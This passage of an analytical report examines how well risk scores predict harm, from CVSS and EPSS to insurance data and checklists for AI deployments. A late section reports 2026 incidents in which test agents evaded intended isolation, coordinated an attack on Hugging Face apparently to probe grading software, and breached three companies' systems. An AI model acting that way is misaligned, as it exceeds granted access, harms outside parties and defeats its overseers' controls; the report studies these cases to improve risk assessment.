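Even as a measure of severity, the score depends on who answers the questions. In *Shedding Light on CVSS Scoring Inconsistencies*, Wunder, Kurtz and colleagues (2023) asked 196 people who use CVSS to score four flaws each. One was a Chrome browser flaw similar to the example above. About 70% gave the official answer, that an attacker could be anywhere on a network, and 30% answered that the attack happens on the machine. The second answer lowers the example's score from 8.8 to 7.8. If no victim had to do anything, the same disagreement would move it from 9.8 ("Critical") to 8.4 ("High"). For an Adobe Acrobat flaw that attackers exploit with a malicious document, the split was 60 to 40.

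Nine months later, 59 of the participants scored the same flaws again, and 68% of them changed at least one of their four severity ratings. Individual ratings probably changed less often than that, since a one-in-four chance of each rating changing would produce about the same percentage.

Wunder and colleagues also picked common types of flaw and questions that experts had already called troublesome, so assessors probably agree more on other questions. But in an earlier survey that they cite, where most of the flaws were chosen at random, 38% of ratings differed in severity from those in the official US database. Accuracy depended more on the questions than on assessors' experience or knowledge of the manual, which 30% had never read, so clearer questions would probably help more than training. These disagreements also affect AIVSS, because about half of any difference in the CVSS score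 would carry over to the refund agent's score.

### High scores and real attacks

In *Comparing vulnerability severity and exploits using case-control studies* (2014), Luca Allodi and Fabio Massacci tested whether CVSS could nevertheless identify the flaws that attackers use. They borrowed the case-control method from the 1950s research that linked smoking to lung cancer. They counted a flaw as attacked if Symantec, an antivirus company, had recorded attacks on it, and they compared three sources of flaws. An earlier version of the paper, *My Software has a Vulnerability, should I Worry?* (2013), gives detailed results. Each share in the table excludes flaws that appear in a row above it.

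| Source | Flaws listed | Share with recorded attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Exploit kits, which criminals buy to attack others | 114 | 76% |
| A public collection of attack code | 8,122 | 4.1% |
| The US National Vulnerability Database | 49,599 | 2.1% |

In the national database, 79% of the attacked flaws had a CVSS score of at least 6, but so did 56% of the others. A score of 6 or more therefore multiplied the odds of an attack by only 1.4, the same factor as for a moderate or high rating of violence risk. A score of 9 or more multiplied the odds by about 3.6, although only 9% of the flaws that scored this high had recorded attacks.

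Attacked flaws might differ from other flaws in ways that distort this comparison, so Allodi and Massacci drew random samples that matched the attacked flaws in the kind of damage they allow. They repeated the sampling 400 times.

| Matched sample | Attacked, score of 6 or more | Attacked, score below 6 | Difference, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| National database | 5.0% | 1.4% | 3.5 |
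| Public attack code | 11.8% | 1.3% | 10.5 |
| Exploit kits | 82% | 20% | 62 |

A score of 6 or more adds little to what a security team already knows. In the matched sample from the national database, it raises the chance of an attack from 4.2% to 5.0%. For a flaw found in an exploit kit, the chance is 76% before considering the score and 82% with a score of 6 or more. The comparison unfairly favors exploit kits, because criminals use them to carry out attacks, so a flaw's presence in a kit is nearly the same as the outcome being predicted.

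Allodi and Massacci judge CVSS too harshly when they conclude that relying on it alone reduces risk by only 3–4%, compared with 43% for seat belts. The seat-belt figure is a relative reduction in deaths, while theirs is a difference in percentage points. In relative terms, flaws that scored below 6 were 72% less likely to be attacked, though this estimate rests on only four attacked flaws. Matching on damage also removes part of what CVSS measures, since damage is half of the formula. The unmatched figures avoid both problems and still show that a cut-off of 6 is nearly useless for choosing what to fix.

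### Estimating the chance of an attack

The Exploit Prediction Scoring System (EPSS) directly estimates the probability that someone will exploit a software flaw. *Exploit Prediction Scoring System (EPSS)* (Jacobs, Romanosky and colleagues, 2019) introduced the first version, which covered the year after a flaw's publication. It used 16 variables and fitted in a spreadsheet. Security teams plan repairs about a month ahead and found a year too long, so later versions predict attacks in the next 30 days.

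The third version, which Jacobs and colleagues described in 2023, uses 1,477 variables. They include whether attack code is public, who made the software, how often people mention the flaw on Twitter, and the answers to the CVSS questions. The model combines many decision trees, each fitted to correct the errors of the previous ones. Four organisations supplied records from sensors that detect attacks on networks and computers. Between July 2016 and December 2022, these sensors detected attacks on 12,243 of 192,035 published flaws.

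The developers fitted the final model to data from November 2021 to October 2022. They then scored every flaw as it stood on 1 December 2022 and counted attacks over the next 30 days. They call positive predictive value "efficiency" and sensitivity "coverage".

| Rule for choosing flaws to fix | Flaws selected | Efficiency | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| EPSS of 0.36 or more | 3.5% | 78.5% | 67.8% |
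| CVSS of 9.7 or more | 13.7% | 6.5% | 32.3% |
| Attacker needs no access rights | 70% | 5.1% | 88.1% |
| On the US government's list of exploited flaws | 0.5% | 53.2% | 5.9% |
| In Metasploit, a public attack toolkit | About 1% | 60.5% | 14.9% |

The first two cut-offs gave each score its best balance of efficiency and coverage. To reach 82% coverage, a company would have to fix about 110,000 flaws if it used CVSS and just under 14,000 if it used EPSS.

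An EPSS score above the cut-off multiplied the odds of an attack by about 86, and a CVSS score above its cut-off multiplied them by about 2.5. The two rows may not cover exactly the same flaws, since the CVSS figures imply that attackers used 2.8% of flaws that month and the EPSS figures imply 4%, but this can't explain such a large gap between the scores.

Even with a likelihood ratio of 86, most flags would be wrong if the events were as rare as in the invented AI example. A checklist with the same sensitivity and specificity would catch about 14 of the 20 severe events and raise 78 false alarms, so 15% of its flags would be correct.

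EPSS is also well calibrated. When Jacobs and colleagues grouped flaws by predicted probability, the share attacked in each group closely matched the prediction. EPSS's Brier score was 0.016, less than half the 0.039 that predicting 4% for every flaw would have scored. Good calibration lets a company combine the scores of several flaws, which OWASP's severity scores don't allow. If a server has 12 flaws, each with a 2% chance of attack, and the attacks are independent, the chance that someone attacks at least one is $1 - 0.98^{12}$, or 22%.

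The model was tested on a new period, but its training data already included nearly all of the flaws. Attacks also tend to persist, and sensors recorded them on an average of more than 500 separate days for each exploited flaw. Much of the model's success may therefore come from recognising flaws that were already under attack. A comparison with a list of the flaws attacked in November would have been useful, as would separate results for flaws published after the training data ended, but Jacobs and colleagues report neither.

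### Keeping EPSS accurate

EPSS needed many flaws and frequent attacks. Nearly 8,000 flaws came under attack in the test month alone. Sensors report every day, so the developers can test a prediction after 30 days instead of waiting years. Every published flaw also has a public identification number, which lets researchers link a sensor's record in one country to attack code posted in another.

The developers also have to refit the model. Empirical Security's *Introducing EPSS v4*, which announced the fourth version in March 2025, reports that the third became slightly less accurate over two years. In its comparison, fixing every flaw with a CVSS score of 7 or more covered 74.6% of attacked flaws but required fixing 50.7% of all flaws, at 6% efficiency. The fourth version reached about the same coverage by selecting 6% of flaws, at 47% efficiency.

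Empirical Security's *EPSS V5 Is Here* reports that the fifth and current version of EPSS scored 0.633 on data from 4 May 2026, compared with 0.514 for the fourth version and about 0.025 for random guessing. The measure appears to be the area under the precision-recall curve. The third version reached 0.78 on that measure in 2022, but this doesn't show that EPSS has become worse, because the base rate and the sources of attack data have both changed. The improvement over the fourth version was measured on a single date. Empirical Security produces the scores and sells hourly updates and support, so an independent test would be welcome.

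All these results concern attacks that sensors can detect. Most sensors look for known patterns, so they miss an attack if nobody has written a pattern for it. In 2022 they mainly monitored public-facing networks and were poorly suited to detecting attacks on cars, medical devices or industrial equipment. Famous flaws may be easier to predict because people write about them, and easier to detect because people write patterns for them. If so, the results would overstate how well EPSS predicts attacks on obscure flaws.

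The sensors also record attempts that fail and attempts against targets that don't have the flaw. Some attempts come from researchers, although Jacobs and colleagues believe the share is small. A high EPSS score therefore means that someone will probably try to exploit the flaw somewhere. A company still has to work out whether an attack would succeed against its own systems and how much damage it would do.

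### Insurance questionnaires and claims

Insurance claims are closer to the harm that a company cares about. Marsh McLennan, a large insurance broker, asks clients hundreds of questions about their security. *Using data to prioritize cybersecurity investments* (2023) compares the answers with US claims from November 2020 to November 2021. It also counts incidents that clients reported to insurers but that caused no insured loss. By this definition, 9.6% of organisations had an incident.

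For each question, Marsh McLennan divided the incident rate among organisations that answered "no" by the rate among those that answered "yes". A ratio of 2 means that organisations without the control had incidents twice as often.

| Control | Answered "yes" | Ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Software automatically enforces secure settings | 96% | 5.58 |
| Central control of administrator rights on desktop computers | 35% | 2.92 |
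| Advanced security software on computers | 82% | 2.23 |
| Aims to fix flaws with CVSS scores of 7.0 to 8.9 within a week | 24% | 2.19 |
| Tests staff with fake phishing emails every year | 89% | 1.76 |

Marsh McLennan described the ratio of 5.58 as "nearly six times less likely" in its press release. But only 4% of organisations answered "no" to that question. If the 9.6% incident rate applies to the same organisations, then out of every 1,000, about 18 of the 40 that answered "no" had an incident, as did about 78 of the 960 that answered "yes". Flagging only the organisations that answered "no" would therefore miss about four-fifths of the incidents, even though this question had the highest ratio.

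Marsh McLennan does not report the sample size or confidence intervals. With 1,000 organisations, the 95% interval for the ratio of 5.58 would run from about 3.7 to 8.3, and with 250, from about 2.5 to 12. The true ratio is probably lower, because the highest of many uncertain estimates is usually high partly by chance.

The comparison also treats each control separately and doesn't adjust for the kind of organisation. Schools and universities had an incident rate of 18.8%, and 74% of them ran phishing tests. Manufacturers had an incident rate of 7.0%, and 91% ran the tests. Some of the apparent benefit of phishing tests could therefore reflect other differences between these kinds of organisation.

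The results for multi-factor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity at login, show how such ratios can mislead. Requiring it for all remote logins had a ratio of 1.25. Requiring it for administrators had a ratio of 0.85, and requiring it for the most sensitive data had 0.84, so organisations with either of the last two protections had incidents slightly more often than those without. Organisations that answered "yes" to all three questions did better than those without the controls, with a ratio of 1.44. Marsh McLennan concludes that the protection works only when organisations apply it broadly. That may be true, but chance or differences in size between organisations could produce the same pattern.

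Help Net Security's *Cybersecurity signals* (2025) describes a later analysis of thousands of organisations, which reported modest effects. Marsh McLennan's *Incident response planning emerges as a key cybersecurity control* (2025) reports that organisations that rehearse their response to a breach were 13% less likely to have a material incident. Each 25-percentage-point increase in the share of computers with software that detects and responds to attacks was associated with a 10% lower likelihood of a breach. Rehearsals deal with what happens after a breach, so they probably don't prevent many breaches directly. Marsh McLennan suggests that planning encourages better security habits. Asking about rehearsals can still help to predict claims, but a company that held them only to improve its score might gain little protection.

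### Answers from inside and evidence from outside

The organisations supplied these answers themselves. Insurers may now refuse cover or charge more if certain controls are missing, so a client has a reason to report a control as fully in place when it is only mostly in place. Marsh McLennan doesn't state whether every organisation answered before its incident. If a company installed better software after an attack and then answered, it could appear to have had the software during the attack, which would make the control look less effective.

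Bitsight sells security ratings based largely on what it can observe from the internet, such as badly configured servers, so its clients can't improve their ratings just by giving better answers. Bitsight's *Make better cybersecurity decisions with trusted data analytics* describes a Marsh McLennan study of thousands of organisations, some with incidents and some without. The study found that 14 of Bitsight's measures had a statistically significant correlation with incidents. With thousands of organisations, even a weak relationship can be statistically significant, so this doesn't show that the measures predict incidents well. Observing from outside also misses most internal controls, such as whether staff rehearse for a breach.

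Both companies have a commercial interest in these findings. Bitsight sells the ratings, and Marsh McLennan arranges insurance, advises clients on security and planned to use its results in a model of cyber losses. The findings may still be correct, but outside researchers can't readily check them because Marsh McLennan's questionnaire and claims data are proprietary.

### Which conditions AI deployments meet

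AI deployments resemble insured organisations more than they resemble software flaws, and they lack most of what made EPSS work.

| | EPSS, third version | Marsh McLennan, 2023 | AI deployments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unit scored | A published flaw | An organisation | One system in one organisation |
| List of all units | Public | The broker's clients | None |
| Outcomes | Nearly 8,000 flaws attacked in a month | 9.6% of organisations in a year | 0.2% in a year, in the invented example |
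| Who records outcomes | Sensor networks, daily | The broker | Mostly the organisation itself |
| Link between score and outcome | Public identification number | Client records | No shared identifier |

At a base rate of 0.2%, evaluators would need about four million deployment-years to observe as many severe events as there were attacked flaws in one month of EPSS's data. An insurer could cheaply add AI questions to its existing forms, but it would need many clients and would face the same problem with self-reported answers. It could reduce that problem by checking some answers against system logs, for example to see whether a person approves every large refund.

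A published flaw is also identical on every computer that has it, so an attack on one company is evidence about the risk to others. The refund agent is a single system with its own permissions and customers. The closest AI equivalent of a software flaw is a weakness in a model used by many deployments, such as a phrase that gets past the model's safeguards. If companies pooled their logs, researchers could count how often people try the phrase and estimate the chance of another attempt next month. The retailer would still have to find out whether the phrase works on its own agent and how much money the agent could pay out before anyone noticed.

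## Conditions under which predictions fail

The Exploit Prediction Scoring System (EPSS) became less accurate within two years, even though its developers could check it against thousands of attacks a month. A checklist for AI deployments could go out of date too. It could also fail if organisations act on the scores, if system owners learn how to get low scores, if one fault causes many failures, or if the worst event happens in a system that nobody scored.

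### When acting on the score changes the outcome

In the invented example, the score flagged 12 of the 20 deployments that had a severe event. Suppose the organisation adds safeguards to every flagged deployment, which reduce the events there from 12 to 6. The 8 events in unflagged deployments still happen. At the end of the year, an evaluator counts 14 events, 6 of them in flagged deployments, so apparent sensitivity falls from 60% to 43%. If the safeguards had prevented all 12 events, apparent sensitivity would be zero.

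Lenert, Matheny and Walsh (2019), in *Prognostic models will be victims of their own success, unless…*, warn that when clinicians respond to a model's predictions, their response may change the outcomes later used to judge the model. Balcarcel, Mehta and colleagues (2025), in *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models*, give the example of a model that predicts dangerously low blood pressure within six hours. Doctors see the warning and give fluids and a steroid, the patient's blood pressure holds, and the model appears to have overestimated the risk. The models that lead to the most effective treatment can therefore have the worst measured accuracy.

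Computer scientists call predictions that influence outcomes "performative". Sometimes that influence is the purpose of the prediction. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026) gives the example of some US school districts that predict which students will fail to graduate and then help them, hoping the predictions turn out wrong.

A fall in accuracy can be good news, but it can also mean that using the score caused harm. Suppose the organisation used to review every deployment, but reviews only the flagged ones after adopting the score. Without reviews, events among the unflagged deployments double from 8 to 16.

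| | Events, flagged | Events, not flagged | Total | Apparent sensitivity | Positive predictive value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before anyone acts on the score | 12 | 8 | 20 | 60% | 1.2% |
| Safeguards added to flagged deployments | 6 | 8 | 14 | 43% | 0.6% |
| Reviews withdrawn from the others | 12 | 16 | 28 | 43% | 1.2% |

The last two rows have the same sensitivity, and in both the AUC calculated from the flags alone drops from 0.75 to 0.66. But the organisation prevented six severe events in one case and caused eight in the other.

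Van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues (2023), in *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies*, analysed a simple case in which a treatment that everyone or no one used to get now depends on a model's prediction. A higher AUC after this change can accompany benefit or harm, depending on whether everyone or no one got the treatment before and whether high-risk or low-risk patients get it now. In their hypothetical example, a hospital starts giving palliative radiotherapy only to the cancer patients predicted to live longest, who have slow-growing tumours. Fast-growing tumours respond better to radiotherapy, so the patients who lose the treatment are those it would have helped. They die sooner, as the model predicted, and its AUC is still good.

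A company could similarly stop spending engineers' time on high-scoring AI agents because it expects to retire them. Unrepaired faults may then cause the failures that the score predicted.

Van Amsterdam and colleagues also show that if a model is well calibrated both before and after people use it to choose treatments, using it has not changed outcomes. Similarly, if flagged deployments still fail at a rate of 1.2% after the organisation adds safeguards, the safeguards probably don't work, unless the underlying risk rose in the meantime.

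#### Why refitting can make matters worse

Refitting a miscalibrated score to new outcomes can make its predictions wrong again if those outcomes reflect safeguards bought because of the score. Suppose a safeguard costs $4,000 per deployment and halves the risk of a $1 million loss. At a risk of 1.2%, it prevents about $6,000 in losses on average, so the organisation buys it for every flagged deployment. The next year's data show a risk of only 0.6%. The organisation refits the score to these data, calculates that the safeguard would prevent only about $3,000 in losses, and cancels it. The risk returns to 1.2%, and the organisation buys the safeguard again the year after that.

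*Performative Prediction* (2020) gives conditions under which repeated refitting converges. Roughly, a small change in the model must cause only a small change in the data. A cut-off breaks this condition because a tiny change in predicted risk can switch a safeguard on or off. Even when refitting converges, the final model is accurate for the outcomes that result from its use, but a different model might have led to better outcomes.

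*Evaluating and Correcting Performative Effects of Decision Support Systems* (2024) offers a way out of the cycle by interpreting the warning as an estimate of what the risk would be if nobody had received it. For the flagged deployments, that risk is still 1.2%, however many events the safeguards prevent. Balcarcel and colleagues recommend estimating the risk under each course of action, so a flagged deployment would get two figures, 1.2% without the safeguard and 0.6% with it. Nobody observes the same deployment both ways, so the estimates have to come from a randomised trial, or from ordinary records plus the assumption that nothing unrecorded influenced which deployments got the safeguard.

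#### Testing whether the score has an effect

Comparing outcomes in the years before and after a score's introduction gives weak evidence of its effect, because other things change too. *Strategies for Embedding Prediction Models in Clinical Decision‑Making Workflows* favours randomised evaluations and cites a trial of an early-warning system based on nurses' records. The trial's preliminary results, which have not been peer reviewed, suggest a 35.6% reduction in deaths.

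Gower-Winter and Krempl (2026), in *Actions Have Consequences*, propose assigning predictions at random and comparing the outcomes. If $m$ is the average of the two groups' event rates and $d$ is the difference between them, the estimated minimum number of cases in each group is

$$N = 3.841 \times \frac{2m(1-m)}{d^2}.$$

The constant 3.841 corresponds to a 5% chance of a false positive. Instead of assigning flags at random, an organisation could randomly choose which of the flagged deployments get the new safeguard. With event rates of 1.2% and 0.6%, the formula requires about 1,920 deployments in each group, or 3,840 in total, which is nearly four times the 1,010 available. A trial of that size would detect the difference only about half the time. An 80% chance of detecting it requires about 3,900 per group, so the organisation would have to score roughly 78,000 deployments to find enough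 flagged ones.

The method also assumes that predictions affect all deployments equally, so it could miss an effect that helps some and harms others. Leaving flagged deployments without a safeguard is hard to justify if the organisation already knows that the safeguard works and can afford it for all of them. If the organisation can't afford it for all of them, a lottery is a fair way to decide which deployments get it first.

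A much easier check is to review the records of what each team did after a flag. If teams added safeguards to only 50 of the 1,010 flagged deployments, those safeguards could hardly explain a fall from 12 events to 6, and the evaluator should look for another cause.

### When owners learn which answers lower the score

Unlike adding safeguards, gaming the checklist changes a deployment's answers without changing its risk. *Incentive-Aware Machine Learning* (2025) surveys models of this behaviour, which start from what people gain by adapting their answers. An owner who fills in the checklist for their own system may gain a great deal by avoiding a high rating, which, as Murphy and Matthews point out, can delay a launch or force a team to pay for more controls.

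The refund agent scored 13 points, just enough for a flag. The retailer can remove the flag in any of these ways:

| What the retailer does | New total | Likely effect on the risk |
|---|---|---|
| A person reads and approves every refund | 11 | Falls |
| A person approves refunds in batches of 500 with one click | 11 | Hardly changes |
| The form says a person approves every refund, but nobody does | 11 | None |

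Optimism and habit can make a risk score too low even when nobody lies. Murphy and Matthews describe how teams can drift into accepting more risk through many small decisions to go ahead despite a known concern. Researchers on industrial accidents call this "normalised deviance".

Gaming can be hard to detect from the usual statistics. Suppose a third of the owners of flagged deployments get their totals below the cut-off without reducing the risk, and their deployments are as risky as the other flagged ones. The score now flags 673 deployments, including 8 of the 20 that have events. Sensitivity has dropped from 60% to 40%, but the positive predictive value is still 1.2%, so an evaluator who follows up only the flagged deployments would not notice the drop in sensitivity.

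A cluster of scores just below the cut-off is one sign that owners are aiming to stay under it. Suppose 480 deployments scored 12 points and 390 scored 13 before the organisation announced its rule, and a year later 700 score 12 and 170 score 13. Many owners probably aimed for 12. Some may have got there by adding a real safeguard, so the cluster helps identify which systems to check but doesn't prove that anyone cheated.

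The better test is to have outsiders rescore a random sample of systems from logs and settings, then check whether the owners' totals are lower on average. High inter-rater agreement within the owner's team is no substitute, because two colleagues who both want to launch may give the same wrong answers. A small sample can be enough to reveal a problem. If 5% of forms contain a false answer, checking 60 of them gives a 95% chance of finding at least one.

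Murphy and Matthews expect documented evidence to discourage careless ratings, since a reviewer can check it later and the assessor's reputation is at stake. The deterrent depends on how often reviewers check. If a low score saves a team a $5,000 security test and auditors check 5% of forms, an owner who cares only about money will be honest only if getting caught costs more than $100,000.

Organisations could keep the checklist's weights secret, but system owners would then be unable to check or challenge their scores, and they could guess most of the weights anyway. Choosing items that are hard to improve without lowering the risk would help more. For example, an owner can satisfy "Does a person approve each refund?" on paper even if a reviewer approves refunds in batches of 500. Measuring the number of refunds each reviewer approves per hour from the system's logs would reveal this.

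System owners have little reason to understate risks while a score is only an experiment. Once a high score can stop a launch, they have more reason to do so, and validation results from the experimental period no longer reflect how people fill in the form. The evaluators then need to test the score again.

### When systems change faster than outcomes accumulate

The research organisation Epoch AI combines the results of many tests of language models into a capabilities index. It found that GPT-4 led the index for about a year after its release in March 2023, and that the second-longest lead, by OpenAI's o1, lasted just over three months. According to The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year*, the top model has changed 17 times since February 2024, and models have held the lead for a median of about seven weeks.

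These figures overstate how quickly an ordinary deployment changes, because the retailer doesn't have to switch whenever another company takes the lead. A single supplier's release dates are a better guide. Epoch AI lists GPT-5 on 7 August 2025, followed by GPT-5.1, 5.2, 5.4 and, on 23 April 2026, 5.5. A retailer that scored its agent on the first date and always moved to the supplier's newest main model would have changed models four times in less than nine months. The outcome at the end of the follow-up year would provide little evidence about the agent it had scored at the start.

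Murphy and Matthews respond to the problem of outdated statistics by arguing that an assessor can always observe a system's current features, such as how many people it affects, what data it handles and what tests it has passed. An assessor can treat a new capability with no track record the same way.

A checklist risk score can become inaccurate even while every answer on the form stays true. A checklist that gives 3 points for a feature assumes that the feature makes harm more likely, and by roughly how much. That assumption can become outdated. Keeping the description of the system current helps, but it does not correct outdated point values.

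Software flaws may be an example. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports that 21 notable organisations disclosed about 1,500 serious flaws in June 2026, more than 3.5 times the monthly record before the release of Claude Mythos Preview, a model that can find flaws by itself. A company that takes a month to fix serious flaws would give the same checklist answer as a year earlier, but it may now have several times as many unfixed flaws at any moment, and attackers may have similar tools. Disclosures aren't attacks, though, and finding flaws early could make software safer in the long run. The weight for slow repairs might therefore need to go up or down, and the company's answer doesn't show which.

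The relation between score and risk can also change inside the organisation. When the refund agent got one refund in 20 wrong, its reviewer had a reason to read each one carefully. If a new model gets one in 2,000 wrong, the same reviewer may stop reading them. The checklist answer "A person approves large refunds" would still be true, but the approval would offer less protection.

Items about impact should stay valid longer than items about likelihood. For example, an agent with no access to money can't pay any out, whichever model it runs on. The reply therefore works best for the part of Murphy and Matthews's score that measures what is at stake, and worst for the part meant to measure how likely a failure is.

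Some medical scores have become less accurate in use. *From model failure to system harm* reports that a model used nationally by the US Veterans Health Administration lost positive predictive value and produced more false alarms over time. *Validation is not enough* argues that even a successful test at another hospital shows only how a model performs under similar conditions, and that clinical practice can vary substantially from one year to the next.

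#### How long it takes to notice

This kind of decay is slow to detect when events are rare. Suppose the checklist's true sensitivity falls from 60% to 30%. With 20 events a year, it would flag about 6 instead of 12. If sensitivity were still 60%, it would flag 6 or fewer less than 1% of the time, so a year's data would probably reveal the decline. A quarterly check would cover only five events. If an organisation raises the alarm whenever the checklist flags at most one of the five, it will detect the decline about half the time and raise a false alarm in 9% of the quarters in which sensitivity is still 60%.

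Changes in the checklist answers are much easier to monitor, because every deployment has a completed checklist. If the share of agents that can move money rises from 5% to 30%, the organisation can see within weeks that it is applying the score to a different population. That is a good reason to bring the next validation forward, although it doesn't prove that the weights are wrong. The weights can also become wrong while the answers stay the same.

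The simplest remedy is to give scores an expiry date and treat a new model, tool or permission as the start of a new deployment. Evaluators then know which version each outcome belongs to. They observe each version for less time, but the total number of deployment-years stays the same.

Updating the weights is harder because data from the last year include only 20 events, while data from the last five years include 100, mostly from systems that no longer exist. With so few events, builders would do better to adjust only the overall level of risk and keep the relative weights. In a simulation based on 130,000 admissions to intensive care, Akhil Vaid and colleagues found no updating method that always preserved a model's performance. HealthDay (2023) reports that one model's specificity fell by 9% to 39% after retraining.

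### When one fault causes many failures

If 15 of the study's 20 severe events were caused by one faulty update to a model that many deployments share, and the other five had unrelated causes, the study would have only six independent causes.

The update can determine the result. In the next table, the score again flags 12 of the 20 events, but 11 of them come from the update, which happened to affect agents that can move money.

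| | Events | Flagged | Share flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faulty update | 15 | 11 | 73% |
| Five other causes | 5 | 1 | 20% |
| **All events** | **20** | **12** | **60%** |

If each cause counts equally, the average share flagged is 29%. An insurer that wants to know how much of last year's loss fell on flagged deployments needs the 60% figure. The 29% is a better guide to how well the score will do next year, because the next faulty update may affect agents that summarise documents and have few points.

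The 60% (12 of 20) is also far less certain than its interval of 39–78% suggests, because that interval assumes 20 independent events. In the extreme case where the 15 affected deployments are so alike that the score flags all or none of them, a standard correction for unequal clusters gives $20^2/(15^2 + 5 \times 1^2)$, or about 1.7 independent events.

Shared causes also change what a score means for an organisation with many deployments. A company with 100 agents, each with a yearly risk of 0.2%, can expect an average of 0.2 failures a year whether or not the risks are connected. If the risks are independent, the chance that five or more agents fail in the same year is about two in a million. If half of each agent's risk comes from a fault that would hit all 100 at once, the chance that they all fail in a given year is one in 1,000.

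Murphy and Matthews's list rightly includes a deployment's dependence on its vendor and the vendor's stability. But scoring one deployment at a time can't show whether 100 highly dependent agents rely on one vendor or on 100, because their forms look the same in either case.

Detecting failures that share a cause requires a record of the model version, the supplier and the latest update for every event. Fifteen failures in the week after an update are easy to recognise as a group if the dates are recorded. A shared weakness that attackers exploit over several months is harder to spot, and an investigator may need to compare the technical details of each case.

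Evaluators can then publish the result with and without the largest cause, here 60% and 20%. Showing both figures warns readers more clearly than a formula would. Statistical corrections for clusters help when there are dozens of them, but they are unreliable with only six causes. Getting more independent causes requires observing more suppliers over more years.

Organisations can also reduce the dependence itself. The update might have caused one severe event instead of 15 if the supplier had first sent it to 5% of deployments and waited a week. A company with 100 agents could run its most important ones on two different models. It would then have to maintain both, and models from different companies may still share a weakness.

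### When the worst event has no precedent or no score

In July 2026, OpenAI launched tens of thousands of AI agents, which it meant to keep isolated from one another, in a test of their ability to exploit software flaws. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), about 1,200 of them found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 then took part in an attack on Hugging Face, an outside company that hosts AI models. Many of the agents had tasks that were accidentally impossible. The attack seemed to be mainly an attempt to learn how the test's grading software worked.

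Later that month, *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (Anthropic, 2026) disclosed that Anthropic's models had gained unauthorised access to the systems of three organisations while working in or with a third party's test environment. Tolomia (2026), in *Anthropic's Claude AI models breached three real companies during cybersecurity tests*, reported that three different models were involved and that someone had connected the environment to the internet by mistake.

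Most checklist scores would not have covered these events, because organisations score the systems they deploy and these agents were still being tested. The four organisations that the agents broke into could have scored all their own AI systems perfectly without learning of the danger.

Yet at least one collection of AI incidents counts such a case. The OECD's *Anthropic AI Models Breach Security During Testing, Prompting Safety Overhaul* (2026) explains that Anthropic's case qualifies because an AI malfunction directly caused unauthorised access. An evaluator who took outcomes from that source would find a severe event with no matching score. She could leave it out, which would make the checklist look more accurate, or count it as a miss. Reporting both results is clearest. If five severe events happened in unscored systems in addition to the 20 in the example, the score flagged 60% of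 the events in scored systems but only 48% of all 25.

#### What a checklist would have recorded

Extending the checklist to tests would be sensible, but it might not have helped much in these cases. An assessor who applied the refund agent's six headings to the test agents would have given them high marks for autonomy and tools. But checklist answers depend on what the assessor believes, and she would probably have written "none" for exposure to outsiders because the developers wrongly believed that the agents were isolated.

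The same problem affects an item that experts had already thought of. OWASP's scoring system, released four months before the attack on Hugging Face, has a factor for agents that coordinate with others. OpenAI's agents were supposed to work alone, so an assessor who relied on the test's design would have scored them 0 on that factor.

A score with fitted weights would have been less able to account for a new danger than one with weights set by experts. If no earlier severe event involved agents that coordinated without permission, the data provide no basis for estimating that item's weight, and a method such as the lasso would probably drop it. Experts can give such a danger some points, but they can also give points to many dangers that will never cause a severe event, and without events nobody can tell the two kinds apart.

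#### What the incident counts can support

Fortune (2026) reports that Anthropic found its three incidents by reviewing more than 141,000 test runs. Incident reports do not usually include the number of runs, which is needed to estimate a rate. Here the rate is about one in 47,000 runs, with a 95% interval from roughly one in 230,000 to one in 16,000. At that rate, a laboratory that carried out a million similar runs would expect about 21 incidents, so a very low risk per run does not rule out a breach.

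The interval assumes that the incidents were independent, but all three involved a third party's test environment. If they had a single cause, the real uncertainty is much greater, and fixing that cause could reduce the rate to almost zero. The rate also can't serve as a base rate for systems in ordinary use, because it is measured per test run rather than per year of deployment.

The attack on Hugging Face is even harder to count. It could be one event, because there was one victim, or about 700, because that many agents took part. The agents divided up the work and shared what they found, so they were not independent, and treating each one as a separate observation would produce hundreds of data points from a single episode. The figure of 700 is also an estimate. METR's investigators spent six days at OpenAI and lacked data on a small part of the relevant activity. To analyse the transcripts,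 they relied heavily on AI agents that they describe as often unreliable.

Both cases also show that a severe event can go unrecorded for a while. The breaches in Anthropic's tests took place between April and July, according to the OECD, and the company disclosed them on 30 July after a review that looked for such cases. A study that stopped collecting outcomes at the end of June would have missed any breaches that had already happened.

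#### Protection that doesn't depend on a prediction

No validation study can test a score on a type of event that has never occurred, so the remedies mostly limit the damage. Organisations can list every place where a capable system runs, including test, training and contractors' environments. Where safety depends on isolation, someone other than the team that built the environment can check from outside whether it is isolated, instead of copying the answer from a design document.

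Hard limits work against dangers that nobody has thought of. If a retailer's payment system caps its refund agent's payouts at $10,000 a day, losing $1 million takes at least 100 days, whether the cause is a phrase that tricks the agent, a faulty update or a dishonest employee. The retailer can set the limit without knowing how likely any of these failures is. The limit must be enforced outside the agent and tested like any other safeguard, and it will block some honest refunds on busy days.

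After an unprecedented event, a good investigation is the most valuable source of new checklist items. According to The Decoder, METR wants independent researchers to establish which models were involved, which safeguards were active, whether a particular part of the training caused the behaviour, and whether the developer's planned fix addresses that cause. METR concedes that a full inquiry could take weeks or months and suggests publishing narrower findings sooner. Such an inquiry might add a checklist question, such as whether anyone has confirmed from outside that agents can't contact each other. Because the question would be based on a single event, the checklist's designers would still have to use judgement to set its weight.

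## Predicting from tests, near misses and scenario models

The builders of a checklist score may wait years for enough severe events to fit or test it. Meanwhile, they can test the AI systems, record failures that nearly became severe, or estimate the probability of each step that leads to a severe event. These methods produce numbers much sooner, but they measure something other than severe events, so the builders need a reason to think the two are connected.

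### From a thousand test queries to a year of use

Suppose the retailer sends its refund agent 1,000 test messages and the agent handles them all correctly. Customers will send 100,000 messages in a year, so the agent could still fail in a way the test missed. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) estimates this risk from the test messages alone. The method uses the fact that a language model chooses its words partly at random, so a message that got a safe reply in the test could get a harmful one next time.

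1. For each test query, they estimate the elicitation probability $p$, the chance that the model responds with the unwanted behaviour. They usually pick one specific harmful response and calculate the model's probability of producing it, which takes a single run of the model.
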